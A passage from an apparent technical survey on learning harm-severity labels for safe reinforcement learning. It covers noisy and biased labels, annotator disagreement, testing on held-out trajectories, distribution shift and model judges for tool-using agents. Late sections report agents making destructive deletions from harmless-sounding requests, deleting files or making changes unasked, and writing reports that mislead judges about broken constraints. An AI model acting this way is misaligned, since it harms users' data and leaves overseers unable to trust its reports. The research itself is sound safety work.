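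The correction is unreliable when severe harm is rare. Suppose an expert rechecks 200 harmless trajectories and finds that the oracle marked 5% of them as severe. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be about 2% to 8%. At 2%, the corrected estimate of the share of severe trajectories is about 5%, and at 8% it is below zero. The miss rate is even harder to estimate, because a random audit of 200 trajectories would contain only about four severe ones.

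### How *TraCeS* copes with flipped labels

Low and colleagues tested *TraCeS* by flipping up to 20% of its accept/reject labels at random, both before and during policy training. Each run used 1,000 labelled trajectories, and the hidden cost limit was 25. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average hidden cost.

| Task | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
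| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,607 / 15.9 | 2,293 / 24.4 | 2,346 / 17.2 |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,344 / 33.9 | 1,373 / 27.3 | 1,310 / 49.0 |
| AntRun | 494 / 23.0 | 469 / 21.0 | 364 / 18.8 | 310 / 25.8 |
| CarRun | 566 / 21.4 | 544 / 17.8 | 532 / 11.7 | 457 / 27.4 |

They conclude that with up to 10% noise, the cost stays near or below the limit on every task and the reward declines only slightly. This matches the results for Ant and CarRun, but Hopper's cost was already more than a third over the limit at 5% noise, and AntRun lost about a quarter of its reward at 10%. At 20% noise, the average cost exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, by almost double on Hopper and by a little on the other two. AntRun's reward was 37% lower than with clean labels.

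The results also became less predictable. The standard deviation of Hopper's cost between runs rose from 4.7 with clean labels to 55.2 at 20% noise. That makes the averages uncertain, and a user who trains a single policy could get one far over the limit. *TraCeS* gets worse with noise, so it can't be called robust, but it doesn't fail completely. Even with no flipped labels, the simpler baseline, which learns a cost and a limit together, had an average cost of 487 on Hopper with the same number of trajectories.

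Low and colleagues expect noise to make the policy more cautious because it widens the gap in the Jensen bound. There may be a simpler reason. If the oracle flips 20% of labels, an estimator that fits them well gives even a harmless trajectory an acceptance probability of only 0.8. The cost of that trajectory is $-\log 0.8\approx0.223$, more than twice the budget of 0.105 for a required acceptance rate of 0.9. No policy can then meet the budget, and training keeps raising the penalty on predicted harm. At 10% noise, a harmless trajectory uses up the whole budget. A user who knew that the flip rate was 20% could lower $d$ to

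$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74,$$

which asks for the same true acceptance rate. This would account for the lost reward on AntRun, but not for the extra cost on Hopper.

The simulated mistakes are also easier to overcome than many human mistakes. The oracle labels each trajectory at 40 or 50 checkpoints, and the test decides separately whether to flip each label. At 5% noise, a trajectory with 50 labels has two or three wrong ones on average. Since *TraCeS* assumes that violations are irreversible, a single "reject" followed by a long run of "accept" is easy to recognise as a mistake. A person who overlooks a violation would probably also get every later checkpoint wrong, and those labels would look consistent.

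*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* tests how noise affects a different kind of feedback. Its method learns costs from comparisons between pairs of trajectories and from labels that mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe. The test measures the distance between the learned and true cost distributions, with 0 for a perfect match. When a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, the distance rose from 16.8 with clean comparisons to 24.5 at 5% noise, 36.8 at 10% and 82.8 at 30%. A standard preference model started much further away, at 42.7, but was slightly closer at 30% noise, at 79.6. In a driving task, the method's distance rose only from 5.9 to 9.4 over the same range. The paper attributes the difference between the tasks to lane lines and minimum distances between vehicles, which leave fewer ways to get the costs wrong. The test doesn't measure how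 much harm a policy trained on the learned costs would do.

### A small test with a human annotator

Low and colleagues also tested *TraCeS* with labels from a human annotator. The task was to keep HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from falling over for 150 steps. They switched off the task reward, so the policy learned only from the labels. Each method had three training runs, and the annotator labelled 100 trajectories for each run. The annotator then judged ten new trajectories from each finished policy without knowing which method had produced them.

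| Method | Acceptable trajectories | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *TraCeS* | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 |
| Baseline that learns a cost and a limit | 33.3% | 26.2 |

Each method had 30 judged trajectories, so these percentages correspond to 20, 15 and 10 acceptable ones. *TraCeS* beat RLSF by five trajectories. Even if all 30 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for *TraCeS* would run from about 49% to 81%, which includes the RLSF result.

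The ten judgements in each run aren't independent, because they all come from one policy. With ten judgements per run, the means and standard deviations are enough to work out each run's result: 90%, 60% and 50% for *TraCeS*, 60%, 50% and 40% for RLSF, and 70%, 20% and 10% for the baseline. The baseline's best run beat two of the three *TraCeS* runs. A fourth run of each method could easily change the ranking of *TraCeS* and RLSF.

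The study shows that the agent can learn something from 100 human labels. But it provides little evidence about noisy labels, because a fall is easy to see and the researchers didn't measure how often the annotator was wrong.

### Conflicts caused by missing features

When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed surface type, puddles and pedestrians from the features, the severity model's only input was whether the robot was pushing the box or, for the car, its speed. The oracle still based its labels on the full situation, so it labeled pushing the box as severe in one place but not in another. These conflicting labels explain why learning worked less well without the removed features.

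As with the false penalties from corrections, the model averages the conflicting labels. If 10% of the pushing labels carry a penalty of 10, another 10% carry a penalty of 5 and the rest carry 0, the average is 1.5. With 50 labels the estimate might be 1.2 or 1.9, and with 5,000 it will be very close to 1.5. But the robot needs a prediction near 10 on one surface and 0 on another, and more labels won't produce that. Since every push has the same predicted penalty, the planner lowers the total by pushing the box as few times as possible, which can mean taking the shortest route over the rug.

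The car at least still has one useful feature, its speed. Driving slowly never splashes anyone, so the car could avoid all harm by driving slowly everywhere, but on a 28-step route that would double the cost from 28 to 56. A slack of 15% allows only about four slow moves, and the planner can't use the model to work out which four would matter.

Treating these conflicts as random mistakes would make matters worse. If 10% of pushing labels are severe and someone assumes that the oracle raises false alarms 10% of the time, correcting for that error rate reduces the predicted risk of severe harm to zero, and the model no longer accounts for the rug. Before applying a correction, it is therefore worth replaying some of the conflicting cases and asking the annotator what differs between them, because the answer may be a feature that someone can add.

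A feature can also be present but unreliable, as when a camera misses a puddle. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* handles this for reward machines by replacing each true-or-false feature with the probability that it is true, so the learner doesn't have to treat an uncertain reading as certain. In the paper's example, the probability comes from a sensor with known rates of correct detections and correct rejections. The method still assumes that the agent knows for sure when an episode has ended and that someone has included a feature for puddles.

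### Consistent bias

Suppose a rug's owner considers the harm severe once more than 25% of the rug is dirty, but the person giving the labels uses a threshold of 40%. Trajectories that dirty between 25% and 40% of the rug all get the wrong label, and the rest get the right one. If few trajectories fall in that range, the overall error rate may be only 2 or 3%.

A correction based on this overall rate wouldn't help, because the mistakes aren't spread evenly. Within the range, the miss rate is 100%, so the condition $\mu+\nu<1$ fails and the labels there give no information about the owner's limit. More labels from the same person only increase the model's confidence in the 40% line.

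A planner can also turn this small error rate into frequent harm. If crossing the rug saves time and the user tolerates mild harm, the best route dirties as much of the rug as the model allows. The new policy may then dirty 35 to 40% of it in every run, which the labeller calls mild and the owner calls severe. A bias towards strictness is safer but can leave the agent without a plan. Asking the owner to judge a few trajectories close to the line between mild and severe could reveal either bias, since a difference in standards is most likely to show there.

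### When annotators disagree

People can agree well when they have clear criteria. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, two annotators used criteria written for each case to judge 216 trajectories as safe, unsafe or failed, and they agreed on 210. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), four annotators rated the risk of agents' actions from 0 (likely severe) to 3 (none), and pairs of them gave the same score 91.5% of the time. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raises the figure only to 91.7%, so when these annotators disagreed, they nearly always differed by two points or more. The paper suggests that one-point differences often reflect how people use the scale rather than a real difference of opinion, but such differences were rare in these ratings.

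Annotators can also agree on most trajectories and still label rare harm poorly. Two annotators who each mislabel 5% of trajectories at random, as in the earlier example, would agree on about 90% of all trajectories. But they would agree on only about 18% of the trajectories that at least one of them marks as severe.

Safety labels for driving depend more on the annotator's judgement. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), annotators compared a planner's trajectory with an expert driver's and judged whether it added a threat. Annotators without specific training gave noisier labels, especially in ambiguous cases that called for a strict worst-case judgement. Worked examples showed annotators which future risks to count and when to abstain. The paper still recommends using several trained annotators, because drivers range from conservative to aggressive and people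 interpret the same scene differently.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement over the safety of text into misunderstandings of the task, ambiguous instructions and real differences in values. Better training fixes a misunderstanding and clearer wording fixes an ambiguity, but a difference in values needs a decision about whose view counts. Majority voting treats all three kinds of disagreement the same way. If three people count harm as severe once it affects 10%, 25% and 40% of the rug respectively, the vote always follows the 25% limit, even if the person who chose 10% owns the rug.

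To find out why people disagree, Oesterling and colleagues fit a small, readable model to each annotator's past labels. The models use concepts present in the text, such as a mention of a weapon, and each concept can only lower the text's predicted safety. They predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy. With a similar model for driving, we might find, without asking annotators to explain each label, that one reserves "severe" for splashed pedestrians while another uses it for every fast pass through a puddle.

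Other methods give more weight to reliable people. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate the probability $C$ that each trainer's feedback is right while the agent learns. They build on a rule in which each approval multiplies an action's weight by $C/(1-C)$. An approval from a trainer who is right 90% of the time multiplies it by 9, and five approvals from trainers who are right 60% of the time multiply it by about 7.6. Feedback from a trainer who is right half the time has no effect, and feedback from one who is usually wrong counts in reverse. In preliminary tests with simulated trainers, asking about the actions whose value was most uncertain led to faster learning on most tasks.

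A single reliability score is risky for severity labels. If 2% of trajectories are severe, an annotator who always answers "none" is right 98% of the time and would outrank a careful annotator who raises a few false alarms. Separate scores for misses and false alarms would avoid this problem. But the method would still treat a person with unusual values as unreliable, because it assumes every question has one right answer.

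People who want different things may still agree about serious harm. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study users who have different goals but all want to avoid the same unsafe actions. They prove that a single reward model trained on enough pooled comparisons ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, provided that one unsafe action outweighs anything a user could gain over the whole trajectory. On everything else, the model can favor the preferences of whichever group supplies most of the data. In a test where the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others, the model still separated safe from unsafe trajectories, but it gave too much reward to the majority's preferred speed or direction.

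Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of behaviours from the comparisons, instead of one reward, and let the agent combine them for a new task. Their method greatly reduced unsafe behaviour and was less sensitive to unequal amounts of data. With severity labels, it may be safe to pool all users' labels for harm that everyone considers severe, such as soaking a pedestrian. Whether a splashed pavement counts as mild harm or none is more a matter of taste. In such cases, a separate model or tolerance for each user would prevent whoever labels most from deciding for everyone.

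## Testing on unseen trajectories

Once the agent has a severity model and a new policy, the remaining questions are whether the model correctly labels trajectories it didn't train on and whether the policy avoids harm when the agent follows it. Accurate labels on those trajectories don't guarantee that the policy avoids harm, because replanning changes which trajectories the agent produces.

### Labelling held-out trajectories

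Srivastava and colleagues trained their box-pushing controllers on 75 trajectories and tested them on another 305. For driving, they used 300 for training and 1,155 for testing. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test trajectories that the controller labels correctly, but it can be high even when the controller misses most severe cases. If only 10 of the 305 test trajectories were severe, and a controller missed 8 of them but made no other mistakes, its accuracy would still be 97.4%.

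The F1 score shows the problem because each category gets its own:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

For the severe category, $TP$ is the number of severe trajectories that the model labels "severe", $FN$ is the number of severe trajectories it misses, and $FP$ is the number of other trajectories it wrongly labels "severe". In the example, $TP=2$, $FN=8$ and $FP=0$, so the score is only 0.33.

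| Task | Nodes | F1, none | F1, mild | F1, severe | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box pushing | 4 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 67.0% |
| Box pushing | 5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 68.0% |
| Box pushing | 6 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 69.0% |
| Box pushing | 7 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 86.0% |
| Box pushing | 8 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 91.4% |
| Box pushing | 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 91.3% |
| Driving | 4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 67.0% |
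| Driving | 5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 66.7% |
| Driving | 6 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 74.3% |
| Driving | 7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 89.3% |
| Driving | 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 92.8% |
| Driving | 9 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 91.7% |

Adding a seventh node made the largest difference in both tasks. Srivastava and colleagues chose eight nodes for box pushing and seven for driving because larger controllers take longer to train, and these were the smallest that reached about 90% accuracy and did similarly well in every category. In box pushing, a ninth node barely changed the accuracy but raised the F1 score for severe harm from 0.83 to 0.89, so a user who cares mainly about severe harm might have preferred nine.

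If misses and false alarms are equally common, an F1 score of 0.83 means the controller misses about one severe trajectory in six. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of error, which matters because a miss can lead to harm, while a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious.

The accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. When both come from the same predictions, accuracy is a weighted average of the F1 scores, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. In eleven of the twelve rows, it is higher than all three. An accuracy of 91.3% is also impossible on 305 trajectories, since 278 correct labels give 91.1% and 279 give 91.5%. The accuracies may be averages over several controllers. If the F1 scores are right, the eight-node controller mislabels 14 to 17% of box-pushing trajectories instead of 9%, and the seven-node controller mislabels 13 to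 15% of driving trajectories instead of 11%.

The scores are probably a little too high as well, because Srivastava used these test trajectories to choose among ten random starts. If all ten controllers were really 90% accurate, their scores on 305 trajectories would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, and the best of ten independent scores would average about 92.6%. The actual bias is probably smaller, because all ten controllers faced the same trajectories, so their scores would tend to vary together. A third set of labelled trajectories, kept aside until every choice was final, would have removed this bias.

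### Running the finished policy

To answer the second question, Srivastava and colleagues ran each finished policy 10,000 times in the simulator. The runs differ because one move in ten slips into a neighbouring cell. The researchers labelled each run with the hidden rule rather than the learned controller, so the share of harmful runs estimates the policy's true rate of harm.

Under the history-dependent rules, none of the runs caused harm once the planner had enough slack to find a policy. The true rate could still be above zero. If a policy does harm with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

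$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 runs, the upper limit is about 0.03%, or 300 harmful trips in a million. In the driving task with single-action harm, about 5 runs in 10,000 caused harm, so the true rate is probably between 0.02% and 0.12%.

Smaller tests give much less precise estimates of how often a policy causes harm. Low and colleagues checked their heating and navigation policies on batches of 100 test trajectories, aiming for 95% to be harmless. If exactly 95 trajectories in a batch were harmless, the policy's true harmless rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. For *TraCeS*, they ran each trained policy 100 times, so even a test with no violations would only show that violations occur in less than about 3% of runs.

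A person would need about 28 hours to judge 10,000 runs at ten seconds each. Judging 300 would take 50 minutes and, if none were harmful, would put the upper limit on the rate of harmful runs at 1%. Runs marked as severe would need to be checked again, because someone who wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless runs as severe would report about 50 severe cases in 10,000 runs of a policy that never causes harm.

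The 0.03% limit holds only in the simulator used for the tests, with its map, slips and hidden rule. If that simulator contains no cyclists, more runs won't show whether the car would splash one.

### When the two tests disagree

A controller that mislabels about 9% of held-out trajectories can still lead to a policy with no observed harm, because most kinds of error don't cause any. Here is one way that 90 errors in 1,000 trajectories might divide:

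| Error | Number | Effect when the tolerance for all harm is zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confuses mild and severe harm | 50 | None, because the planner avoids both |
| Labels a harmless trajectory harmful | 30 | Rules out some good routes |
| Labels a harmful trajectory "none" | 10 | Harm, if the planner chooses a route like it |

Only the last ten errors are dangerous, and the planner won't choose those routes if they take longer than a route the controller correctly labels harmless.

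In Low and colleagues' grid tasks, the severity model for box pushing was close to 100% accurate, but the policy trained with the score-function estimator still did a lot of harm. The optimiser probably caused this, since the pathwise estimator almost eliminated the harm. In driving, the model was about 99% accurate, but even the pathwise policy did some harm, and the published averages don't show why.

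Running the severity model on the policy's own trajectories would help find the cause. If the model predicts the harm that the oracle labels, the planner failed to avoid predicted harm. If the model predicts "none" instead, the error is in the model.

Research on reward models for language models shows that the choice of test data also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark correlated negatively with the quality of the language model it produced. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training was a much better predictor. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward that the resulting policy earns, rather than by its accuracy.

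### How replanning moves the agent into unfamiliar territory

Srivastava and colleagues' trajectories came from the original policy with occasional random actions, so a test on some of them measures how well the controller labels behaviour close to that policy. The new policy is supposed to behave differently. Wrapping the box doesn't help the original box-pushing policy, so the box is wrapped in the data only when a random action wraps it. The new policy may wrap it in every run. Similarly, the original driving policy is always fast, while the new one may need to slow down.

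Suppose a car can reach its goal by a main street or a slightly longer side street. Both have puddles with pedestrians beside them, so driving fast on either has severe side effects. Driving slowly is harmless but takes longer. The original policy drives fast down the main street, and random actions send the car down the side street in only 20 of 1,000 held-out trajectories. The severity model correctly labels fast drives down the main street "severe" but wrongly labels fast drives down the side street "none".

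| Route | Share of held-out trajectories | Share after replanning | Share mislabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main street, fast | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Side street, fast | 2% | 100% | 100% |

The error rate is the share of trajectories on each route times the share of them that the model mislabels, added up over the routes:

$$\text{held-out: } 0.98\times0+0.02\times1=2\%,\qquad\text{after replanning: } 0\times0+1\times1=100\%.$$

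On the held-out trajectories, the model is 98% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.99 for severe harm. After replanning, however, every run causes severe harm, and the model labels them all harmless. A planner that looks for the quickest route labelled harmless tends to find the model's mistakes, as in the earlier example of 1,000 short routes.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same failure in agents that learn a reward from people's preferences. The learned reward looked close to the true one on the training data, but optimising it pushed the policy into situations outside that data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

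Collecting more labels from the original policy may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model too simple to represent the true reward can become less accurate as the policy changes, even if it was fitted to unlimited data from the original policy. The seven-node driving controller is too simple to represent the 25% rule exactly, so with unlimited labels it would learn the best approximation for the original routes, which may be poor on the new ones.

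In principle, the old labels can still give an estimate of the new error rate if each held-out trajectory is weighted by how many times more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. In the example, each side-street trajectory gets a weight of 50 and each main-street one gets 0, which gives the correct error rate of 100%. But the weights grow very quickly. Suppose the car picks randomly among eight actions one time in ten, so it takes any particular unusual action with probability 1/80. If the new policy always makes four slow moves that the old one made only at random, a trajectory with all four gets a weight of at least $80^4$, or about 41 million. The estimate would then depend on trajectories that the old policy almost never produced, so it is usually easier to run the new policy and label the results.

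### Relabelling as the policy changes

*TraCeS* collects new labels throughout training and retrains its estimator on the old and new labels together once the oracle has labelled at least 20 new trajectories.

In the two-street example, the first new plan sends the car fast down the side street, and the oracle labels those runs "reject". The estimator learns that the side street is dangerous too, and the next plan slows the car down. If the estimator trained only on the new labels, it might stop rating the main street as dangerous, and a later plan might send the car back there.

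Before policy training, the estimator labelled 89 to 97% of held-out trajectories correctly, depending on the task. Low and colleagues report this only for reference, because the estimator keeps changing and its accuracy on the current policy's trajectories matters more. The proof behind their method also assumes the estimator is accurate on those trajectories.

Relabelling narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the newest labels always come from an earlier version of the policy. The final policy therefore still needs its own test. The side street could also go unlabelled if the estimator is wrong about it with high confidence. Low and colleagues don't compare *TraCeS* with a version that stops relabelling, so it isn't clear how much this step contributes to its success.

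A simple way to monitor the gap is to compare the predicted and actual rates of harm on each new batch of trajectories. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes a similar comparison while training a language model, using an answer key to check all 25,600 answers the model gives in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so the model hadn't found answers whose rewards overstated their accuracy. With severity labels, the warning sign would be the predicted rate of harm falling while the actual rate doesn't.

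### Harder splits

When researchers split one set of trajectories at random, the training and test sets share the same map, kinds of harm and oracle. A harder split tests on conditions kept out of training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes between training and test by the part of the problem they affect. In its grid tests, for example, the agent starts from a different side, or obstacles that stood still in training move one cell at every step.

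For severity models, these splits would be informative:

| Kept out of training | Example | Tests reported for the methods above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New layouts | Puddles and pedestrians in new places | Yes, for labels on single actions |
| Longer trajectories | Train on 28-step routes, test on 60-step routes | None |
| Combinations of features | Puddles and pedestrians never appear together in training | None |
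| Kinds of harm | Train on splashes, test on scraped parked cars | None |
| The oracle | One person gives the labels, another judges the policy | None |

Saisubramanian and colleagues trained on one driving grid and tested on five others with new layouts. Chirra and colleagues changed the robot's body instead. They learned a cost from labels on a simple point robot, then used it without new labels to train a four-legged robot called Doggo. On a task where the robot circles an area, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 and broke the safety rule on 0.18% of steps with the learned cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost. On a task with obstacles, where the cost limit was 40, it earned a reward of 1.20 and had a cost of 37.3 with the learned cost, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 with the true one. The learned cost carried over well, though it made Doggo more cautious. To make this possible,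 Chirra and colleagues left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost model and kept only its readings of the surroundings, so a rule about speed couldn't have carried over.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a useful design for tests like these. Its agents train with obstacles and goals near the centre of the area and then face layouts outside that pattern. In a separate test, they have to run at target speeds left out of training. The paper treats this test as easier because the new speeds come from the same range as the old ones. But its agents observe the cost of their actions as they go, so the results don't show how well a severity model learned from labels would perform.

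In the driving task, testing on longer trajectories would probably expose errors quickly, because a controller that has learned "eight splashes" instead of "25% of the route" will mislabel many of them.

Unseen combinations of features are a particular problem for controllers. A controller stores separate probabilities for each observation, and training estimates them by dividing one expected count by another. If "fast, puddle, pedestrian" never appears in training, both counts are zero and the ratio is undefined. The controller may then keep its random starting values for that observation, even if the training data includes many fast drives through puddles without pedestrians. A neural network would produce an estimate based on similar observations, but the estimate may be wrong. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun,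 a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin. Similarly, if every puddle in the training data has a pedestrian beside it, the data doesn't show which of the two makes a fast drive severe. Testing a severity model on puddles and pedestrians separately would show what it had learned.

A model can't learn from splashes alone that people mind scraped cars. At most, it could detect that the situation is unfamiliar and request a label. A fair test on new kinds of harm would therefore count how often it requests a label and how often it confidently predicts "none".

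Low and colleagues come close to testing a different oracle when they raise the hidden cost limit in *TraCeS* from 25 to 50. The average cost stayed below the new limit on all four tasks, though it reached 49.9 on one. But the estimator was trained on labels based on the new limit, so the experiment shows that the method can learn another rule without testing whether a trained model suits a different oracle. They note that operators may become stricter over time and that such drift in the labels may need extra calibration.

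A simulated oracle applies one fixed rule to every trajectory, so its labeling standard never drifts. The rule often uses the same features the model receives. In the driving task, the controller has to learn how speed, puddles and pedestrians combine, but it already has every feature it needs. A person might also care how deep the puddle is or whether the pedestrian is a child. A harder simulated test would base some of the oracle's labels on a feature the model never receives, as Saisubramanian and colleagues did when they removed surface type and puddles from the features their agents could learn from.

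## Severity labels for language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as functions that send emails, delete files or update a database. These agents also cause side effects while doing what users ask. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a search for harmless-sounding requests that led Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to do damage while operating a computer. The search found 437, and in 100 of these, wording that emphasised a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result led to destructive deletions or resets.

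Most grid-world planners start from a model of what each action does. Nobody has such a model for an office's email, files and databases. The actions are also open-ended, since an email can contain any text and go to anyone, whereas the car in the driving task has only eight actions. Researchers often replace the oracle with another language model that labels the logs, so the labels contain that model's mistakes.

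### Imitated tools and rated risks

ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues published in 2024, uses one language model to imitate tools and another to rate the risk of an agent's actions from the log. The first model generates a plausible output for each tool call, so no real money moves when an agent makes a transfer. The test set has 144 cases and 311 imitated tools.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on ToolEmu. The paper's rubric defines mild harm as small and often reversible, such as deleting an unimportant email still in the trash, and severe harm as significant and often irreversible, such as losing more than $1,000. The judge combines severity and likelihood in one score: 3 for no risk, 2 for possible mild harm, and 1 for either likely mild harm or possible severe harm. A user who tolerates some mild harm but no severe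 harm can't tell from a score of 1 which kind of harm to expect.

Tang and colleagues selected 328 trajectories with risky actions and tested nine models on them in three ways. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when given a short description of the situation and the action, and 60 to 88% of the time when given the full log. When they had to act themselves, starting just before the risky step, they avoided all risk only 5 to 26% of the time. The researchers had chosen situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so this last figure doesn't measure how often the models avoid risk in ordinary use.

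For labelling, the full-log test matters most. A judge with those scores would miss 12 to 40% of harmful trajectories. Newer models may do better. The test also can't measure false alarms because every log in it was risky, so a judge that always answered "risky" would have scored 100%.

### How well model judges agree with people

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with human experts on logs of tool-using agents, and *ANCHOR* (2026) did the same for coding agents that had to follow stated constraints. Neither grades severity. *Chain of Risk* (2026) grades it in models' reasoning and answers, and *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) grades it in proposals that models write, but both study text without tool use.

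| Study | Human labels | Scale | Model judges compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | Experts, 1,476 logs of accidental harm | Safe or unsafe | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 68% alone, 91% with labelled examples |
| *ANCHOR* | Five evaluators, 480 items | Pass or fail | 89% agreement |
| *Chain of Risk* | Three annotators, 80 samples | 1 to 5 | 85–87% exact agreement |
| *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* | Median of human labels | Satisfied, stretched or violated | Judge much milder about failures |

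Model judges, like people, differ in strictness. Luo and colleagues had experts relabel the borderline logs under a strict and a lenient standard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 83% of the strict labels but only 74% of the lenient ones, while Gemini matched 68% of the strict labels and 83% of the lenient ones. The paper's method, AgentAuditor, shows the judge three similar cases with labels and worked reasoning. With these, Claude matched 92% of the strict labels and 86% of the lenient ones, and Gemini matched 91% of both. Luo and colleagues call the method human-level, but they base this claim on three other datasets, two of which concern deliberate attacks or harmful requests.

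An agent's account of its own work can also mislead a judge. In *ANCHOR*, the judge was more lenient than people when an agent's final report acknowledged a constraint the agent had not followed.

The evidence on how well judges rate severity is mixed. In *Chain of Risk*, judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, though on only 80 samples. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, the judge labeled 450 of 470 failures "stretched" and 20 "violated", while people chose "violated" more often than "stretched". If a judge of agents made the same mistake, it would label severe harm as mild. Identifying the kind of harm is also hard. The model trained for this in *AgentDoG* (2026) identified the right kind in about 58% of unsafe trajectories, compared with 31 to 38% for general models.

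Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models could all make the same mistakes. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, had four models score agents from 0 to 5 on tasks with performance targets. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four agreed on whether a trajectory scored 3 or more. The scale is also a poor fit for side effects, because it reserves scores of 3 and above for intentional violations. An agent that carelessly wiped a database could score no more than 2.

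### Rules instead of a judge

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the judge with a list of the changes the user has authorised in each of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. A program counts nearly every other change as a side effect. In one task, where the agent has to reply to a customer's complaint, four of the 11 models tested also added an unrequested comment to a linked ticket. Overall, agents made unauthorised changes in 15% of runs, and in 13% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

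Three annotators judged 106 of these cases without seeing the program's labels. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those, or 92%. Counting the 28 undecided cases, they confirmed only 68% of the labels. In all six disagreements, the program forbade a change that the annotators would have allowed, so it errs towards strictness. Its labels record whether outsiders can see a change, but not how much harm the change does.

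Similar checks are possible for coding agents, because a program can compare the files before and after a task. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, found that in 24% of file-management tasks, one agent running on GPT-5 deleted files without being asked. They still needed a model judge for harm that file comparisons miss, such as unnecessary software installations.

### Training on examples of harmful actions

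*Small agents should know what their tools do* tests whether an agent learns from labelled mistakes. Its simulated office assistant has 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool comes with a declaration of whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it.

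A program replays each trajectory and checks three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, must not repeat an action if doing so would create a duplicate, and must read data before changing it. The program labels each trajectory accept or reject and records the type of any violation, but it doesn't assign a severity category.

The main experiments use Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which makes the assistant's turns in 20,975 example trajectories more probable. Of these, 5,976 come from the simulated office and the rest from public data. The next stage uses 7,580 pairs, each containing a good and a bad next turn for the same conversation. For many pairs, a program creates the bad turn by replacing a correct one with a specific mistake, such as deleting a calendar event when the agent should ask for confirmation.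 Other pairs contrast an efficient turn with a wasteful one. Credit assignment isn't a problem at this stage because the location of the bad turn is known.

#### The objectives

The study compares three ways of learning from the bad turns. Let $p_t$ be the probability the model gives to token $t$ (a word or part of one) of the bad action, and let $n$ be the number of tokens. Let $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ be the changes in the log-probability of the good and bad actions since the end of fine-tuning. The losses are

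$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unlikelihood:}\quad & -\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_t\log(1-p_t)\\
\text{negative preference optimisation (NPO):}\quad & \tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta^-}\big)\\
\text{direct preference optimisation (DPO):}\quad & -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)}}
\end{aligned}
$$

with $\beta=0.1$. Unlikelihood penalises probable bad tokens most. A token with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01. NPO pushes the bad action down more and more gently as it becomes less likely, which keeps the suppression from running away. DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the good turn and the bad one.

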